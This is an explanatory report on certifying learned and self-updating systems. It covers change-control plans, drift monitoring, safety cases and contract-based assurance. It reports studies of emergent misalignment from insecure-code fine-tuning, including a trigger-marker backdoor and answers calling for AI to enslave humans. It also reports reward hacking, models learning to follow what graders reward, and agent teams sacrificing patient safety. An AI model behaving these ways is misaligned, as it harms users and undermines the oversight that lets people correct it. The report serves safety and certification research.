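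These plans suit occasional retraining better than learning from second to second, because the manufacturer can test each new version before release. A plan is only as good as its tests. In the hospital example, the harmful update would pass a test of accuracy on the latest records, because it predicts a 10 per cent risk and 10 per cent of the patients in those records deteriorate. The version that protected patients would fail the same test. A plan for a warning system therefore needs a test that accounts for the effect of treatment.

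### Dynamic certification

Supporters of dynamic certification want regulators to approve particular uses in particular settings and revise those approvals as evidence accumulates. A developer would start with models and laboratory tests, move to closely supervised trials in difficult conditions, and then release the system for limited use with monitoring. A delivery drone might first fly only over an industrial park with little public traffic. New evidence could send a system back to an earlier stage. The idea borrows from drug trials, in which regulators allow wider use step by step.

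This approach can expose common failures early, when fewer people are at risk, but detecting rare failures still requires large amounts of data. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 supervised flights without an accident show only that the accident rate is below about three in 10,000, and the count starts again whenever the system is retrained.

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* proposes a related framework for aircraft, which would extend certification into service by detecting drift and overseeing retraining. The framework is conceptual and based on literature, standards and expert interviews. The paper finds that practical guidance for the period after approval is still vague or left to developers and operators.

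Drift detection is less reliable when the model influences its own data. In the hospital example, the patients' symptoms stay the same, so a monitor that checks the model's inputs detects no change. A monitor that checks outcomes detects a fall in accuracy, which may prompt the retraining that turns off the alerts. Monitoring can detect a change, but someone still has to find the cause before updating the model.

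### When small changes add up

A common objection to approving changes in advance is that many small updates can add up to a system nobody has assessed. Suppose each update to the cubic lane-keeping loop lowers the linear coefficient *k* by 10 per cent. The region of attraction narrows by about 5 per cent each time, which might pass a test with a loose threshold, but after 20 updates its boundary has moved from 1 to 0.35. Comparing every update with the originally approved version, as well as with the previous one, would catch this decline.

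US law applies a similar principle to comparisons between products. Manufacturers often get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

Comparing each change separately with the original can still miss hazards that arise when changes interact. For example, a system might be hazardous when its speed multiplied by its sensor delay exceeds 0.5. If both values start at 0.6, an update that raises either one to 0.8 gives a product of 0.48 and passes. But if one update raises speed to 0.8 and another raises sensor delay to 0.8, the product is 0.64. The FDA asks manufacturers to assess the combined effects of changes, but a plan with ten optional changes allows 1,024 combinations, too many to test thoroughly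 in advance.

However, the manufacturer will release only a few of those combinations, and it can test each one as a complete system before release. This addresses much of the objection, though the effort required depends on the product. Rerunning a fixed set of medical images through a new model takes little effort, while retesting a flight controller would mean repeating the closed-loop simulations, any stability proofs, and some of the flight tests.

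Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a harmful update will pass. If a test wrongly accepts 5 per cent of harmful updates, and a manufacturer submits 20 harmful updates over several years, the chance that at least one gets through is 64 per cent. Reusing the same test data increases the risk, because developers will tend to keep updates that happen to suit those data. A plan therefore needs to specify where fresh test data will come from. For a warning system already in use, those data will include the effects of its own alerts.

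## General-purpose models and groups of agents

Engineers certifying a learned flight controller can list its state variables and write equations for the aircraft, but they can do neither for a general-purpose language model. Such a model works as an agent when it carries out a task by calling tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, and using the results to choose its next step. This forms a closed loop whose state includes the whole conversation, every file the agent can open and the people who read its messages. Nobody has equations for how those people will reply, or a formula that separates harmful advice from harmless advice.

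Reachability analysis and certificate functions therefore do not work for the agent as a whole, though they can cover a small part of its surroundings. Suppose an agent orders supplies through a payment tool that refuses any payment that would take total spending above £500. Spending starts at zero and no step can take it past the limit, so spending minus 500 is a valid barrier function. The proof holds for any model, however much it is retrained. It does not show that the agent buys the right things. If the tool keeps a separate count for each agent, two agents can also spend £1,000 between them.

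Closed-loop testing and the 3/n rule carry over more easily. If 10,000 test conversations contained no dangerous answer, a service with ten million conversations a day could still give up to 3,000 dangerous answers daily.

### Emergent misalignment

Before engineers change a part, they list what else the change could affect. For a language model, such a list can miss most of the effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small data set of 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them.

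They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Some called for AI to enslave humans, for example, or gave dangerous advice. On a wider set of 48 questions, fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions.

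In the control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the users in the examples had asked for it for a computer-security class. A reviewer who read only the assistant's side of the training data could not have told the harmful data set from this harmless one.

Betley and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to accept harmful requests. It accepted far more of them than the insecure-code model, which still refused most. But it seldom gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. A standard test of refusals would therefore have missed most of the change in the insecure-code model. The researchers also trained a model on examples that contained flawed code only when the request included a particular marker. This model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present and less than 0.1 per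 cent of the time when it was absent.

This is an extreme example of multi-directional change, since one update altered the model's code, advice and stated opinions together. A developer who retested only its coding would have found the security flaws but missed the changes in its advice and opinions.

The leading explanation is that a model already contains internal patterns for broad character traits, and narrow training strengthens one of them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found such a pattern and could raise or lower misalignment by adjusting it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes an automated method, tested on two small open models, for finding such patterns and identifying training data that will shift them.

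These patterns are a language model's closest equivalent to a short list of state variables. A developer could measure each one before and after an update, much as an engineer would track the coefficient *k* in the lane-keeping loop. But the automated method starts from a named trait, such as "evil", so it does not reveal changes in traits nobody thought to name.

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations used in training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model on realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction, in domains including health, law and engineering. On more than 80 per cent of over 50 separate tests, it did better than a model trained with the same amount of compute. This is encouraging for developers, but it also gives certifiers further evidence that a small amount of training can change behaviour in almost any area.

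### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Emergent misalignment is surprising because it is so broad. Researchers separately disagree about whether models change suddenly as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described tasks on which small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in response that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

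Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each step right with the same probability, and the scorer gives credit only if all 20 are right:

| Steps right | Whole tasks right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The first column could rise smoothly from one model to the next while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that scoring the same model outputs with smoother metrics often removed the jump. They also used a harsh metric to produce apparent jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any.

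The argument is a good reason to record the smooth metric, because a developer who sees that a model gets 80 per cent of steps right has a warning that the whole-task score does not give. The jump is still a safety concern, because if a dangerous task needs 20 correct steps, a model that improves from 80 to 95 per cent per step becomes about 30 times as likely to complete it.

The choice of metric does not explain emergent misalignment either. Betley and colleagues scored the controls in the same way, and the controls stayed close to zero. However, their scoring used a cut-off, so it could hide a gradual decline in answers that stayed above it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that does not depend on a cut-off. They found that the learned weights changed abruptly during fine-tuning, and that this corresponded to a change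 in the model's behaviour.

### How traits spread during reinforcement learning

Steady pressure during training can also produce a real and rapid rise. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats behaviours as competitors in a population, an idea from genetics. A behaviour that appears in a fraction π of the model's attempts gains weight with each batch of training:

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here θ is the logarithm of the behaviour's weight, κη is a constant of the training recipe, and Ā is how many standard deviations those attempts score above their group's average.

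Suppose the behaviour always scores *g* standard deviations above the alternatives. Since advantages average zero within a group, Ā is then (1 − π)g, and the alternatives lose as much weight as the behaviour gains. The logarithm of its odds therefore rises by 2κηg · π(1 − π) per batch. If 2κηg is 0.1 and the behaviour starts in 1 per cent of attempts, it spreads like this:

| Share of attempts | Batches so far |
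|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 2% | 515 |
| 10% | 950 |
| 50% | 1,080 |
| 90% | 1,215 |

The behaviour takes 950 batches to reach a frequency of 10 per cent and only another 265 to reach 90 per cent, although the reward never changes. At the start, a test of 100 attempts would have a 37 per cent chance of missing it. The report compares predicted with actual changes over 318 training runs. It finds that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helps predict these changes, but that predictions improve when they also include the behaviour's advantage under the reward.

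In December 2026, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, from Apollo Research and three other organisations, published a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. One prediction is that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards.

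If developers spread 1,000 batches evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one environment gets ten batches of reinforcement, whereas a strategy that works everywhere gets all 1,000. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in the environments lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

Evidence from full-scale models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader and some other authority wanted different things. Versions from later in reinforcement learning followed the grader's wishes more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so both results may be right, but a certifier could neither assume the effect in a new model nor rule it out.

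Developers may be able to limit the spread. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) kept what a model learned from detected cheating in a separate set of parameters, which they removed after training. The model still learned the intended task. They have tried this only with small models and simple monitors.

### Teams with a shared goal

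Complexity theorists had argued by analogy that groups of AI systems would fail in ways their members do not, and two studies from late 2026 measured such failures. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents using the same model. Each team had eight coders and a project manager that divided the work into eight parts.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, so the average was at least $1,445.

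Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did, but the gap varied by model and task. Teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

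Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams less often ran the finished program on real data, less often noticed that it missed patients, and less often tried to fix it when they did notice. The next table shows how much each change improved the team's safety score across the models, and how much of that gain these three behaviours explain statistically:

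| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught, points | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 13, not statistically significant | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| One coder in charge of overall safety | 26 | 76% |
| Specification and safety lead together | 32 | 62% |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24 | 84% |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The safety lead could change any file, while the specification apparently worked by making each coder more cautious.

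The statistical explanation is weaker than the comparison of team designs. Another language model labelled the behaviours and was given the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence. In the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The safety score is also a limited measure of quality, because a program that treated every patient would get full marks.

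### Agents working for different people

In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, every agent had the same goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each agent its own user and made the users share something scarce. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models from three developers, and compared the teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. In three of the settings, the two Claude models achieved these average scores:

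| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The first two rows show the completed work's value as a share of the best possible value. A clinic case counts as a success only if an urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the displaced patient gets another one. In the fourth setting, agents placed group food orders or arranged bookings, and the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

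The causes differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four to 16. A team lead with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, it also beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight.

Much of the trouble with group orders resembled the delay problem in control engineering. In 94 to 99 per cent of completed orders, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had read the message before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases, so it often acted on old information. Giving one agent sole control of the checkout hardly helped. A software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages worked much better. With the check, 73 per cent of Opus 5's earlier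 failures succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers reran them without it.

More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents scored 81 per cent without direct messages and 70 per cent with them on the episodes that both kinds of team ran, perhaps because agents without messages could still share information through patient notes. Stricter booking instructions then raised the messaging teams' score from 71 to 95 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues designed these instructions to counter the failures they had observed and tested them on the same 24 scenarios, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

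### Testing agents one at a time

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) includes a test of what results for individual agents leave out. In 24 groups of nine, each agent could request resource A, request resource B or wait. A group completed all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents requested A and at least two requested B. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same random number in their prompts. In another, the experimenters redistributed the same numbers so that each agent in a group saw a different one.

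The agents requested A almost equally often in both conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216 (74 and 73 per cent). With different numbers, the choices within groups were mixed enough for nine groups to complete every job. If all the agents in each group had made the same choice, every group would have fallen short, even with the same overall share of requests for A. Testing agents individually would therefore show nearly the same preference for A in both conditions and could not predict which groups would succeed.

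Teams of agents can also fail to make full use of their best member's ability. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that agents tended to average expert and non-expert opinions, and did so more in larger teams. This averaging was associated with worse performance, but it also made the teams more robust to a hostile member.

Approval for one agent therefore should not extend to a team of copies. A team's approval would have to state the number of agents, their roles, their tools and how messages reach them, and a change to any of these would call for new closed-loop tests. Srinivasan and colleagues also found that a small gap on one task did not predict a small gap on another, so results from one task cannot replace tests on another. These experiments are simulations, many with deliberately conflicting goals, so they do not give failure rates for products in use.

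### Safety cases for general-purpose models

A safety case can combine many kinds of evidence, so it can cover a model that nobody can verify mathematically. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why traditional safety cases still fit AI systems badly. Developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, there may be no correct answers to test it against, and an outside supplier may update it without notice.

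One paper proposes reusable templates that link claims, arguments and evidence, with patterns for newly discovered capabilities, model updates, risk thresholds and comparisons with an existing system. It illustrates the approach with an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts.

The comparison pattern requires evidence that the new system is no worse than the old one, rather than a set of correct answers. But two systems with equal error rates can carry different risks. If 20 human assessors each misjudge 5 per cent of bids for their own reasons, the mistakes fall on different bidders, whereas a model with the same error rate might misjudge the same kind of company every time.

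Claims that a model cannot do something dangerous are also weak because they depend on how hard the testers tried and on the model staying unchanged. Given the insecure-code experiment, a developer could hardly apply such a claim to a new fine-tuned version without new tests, however small the change in the training data.

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes software that keeps the safety case up to date. It stores each test result as a machine-readable record tied to an exact version of a model or data set. When developers combine these parts, rules combine their records, and the software blocks any release that breaks the safety policy. Zhao has built a prototype and tried it on one system that answers questions from retrieved documents.

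Keeping records this way would help with frequent updates, but the rules for combining them need more justification than the records do. In one of Zhao's examples, two image models have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and the combined system gets the lower score, 0.6, as a "conservative" estimate. If the two models fail on different images, both are right on only 40 per cent of the images, so a system that needs both to be right would score 0.4. The same rule would give a team of identical Mythos Preview agents the score of a single agent, but the team's measured score in the sepsis task was 59 points lower.

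### Checked interfaces in physical systems

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) proposes a Foundation Model Assurance Stack that would keep a general-purpose model from directly controlling a car, drone or robot. The model would instead help turn sensor data into an explicit description of the scene, such as a list of objects with their positions. Conventional software would check that description and use it for planning.

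Each interface would have a contract specifying the conditions a component assumes and the behaviour it guarantees. For example, the contract for a vision component might guarantee that in clear weather it reports every pedestrian within 25 metres in at most half a second. The contract for a braking component might guarantee that it stops a car travelling at 15 metres per second within 14 metres of receiving the report. The car covers 7.5 metres during the half-second, so it stops within 21.5 metres. An engineer can prove this from the two guarantees without analysing the vision model's weights.

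The stack has three layers for design: models that assist rather than control, testing against explicit specifications, and formal verification of the contracts and interfaces. A fourth adds Simplex switching during operation. The vision component would also have to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, such as in fog.

Engineers have already used some of these parts. Simplex systems fly on fighter aircraft, and verification tools can handle small controllers. The complete stack is a research agenda, which lists the accuracy of the scene description and the combination of different kinds of evidence among its unsolved problems. The first is probably harder. A report of "no pedestrian, 98 per cent confident" has the right format and a permitted value, so it would pass a simple interface check even with someone standing in the road. The proof about stopping distance would remain valid,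 but it would depend on a false description of the scene, and evidence that such descriptions are accurate would still have to come from testing.
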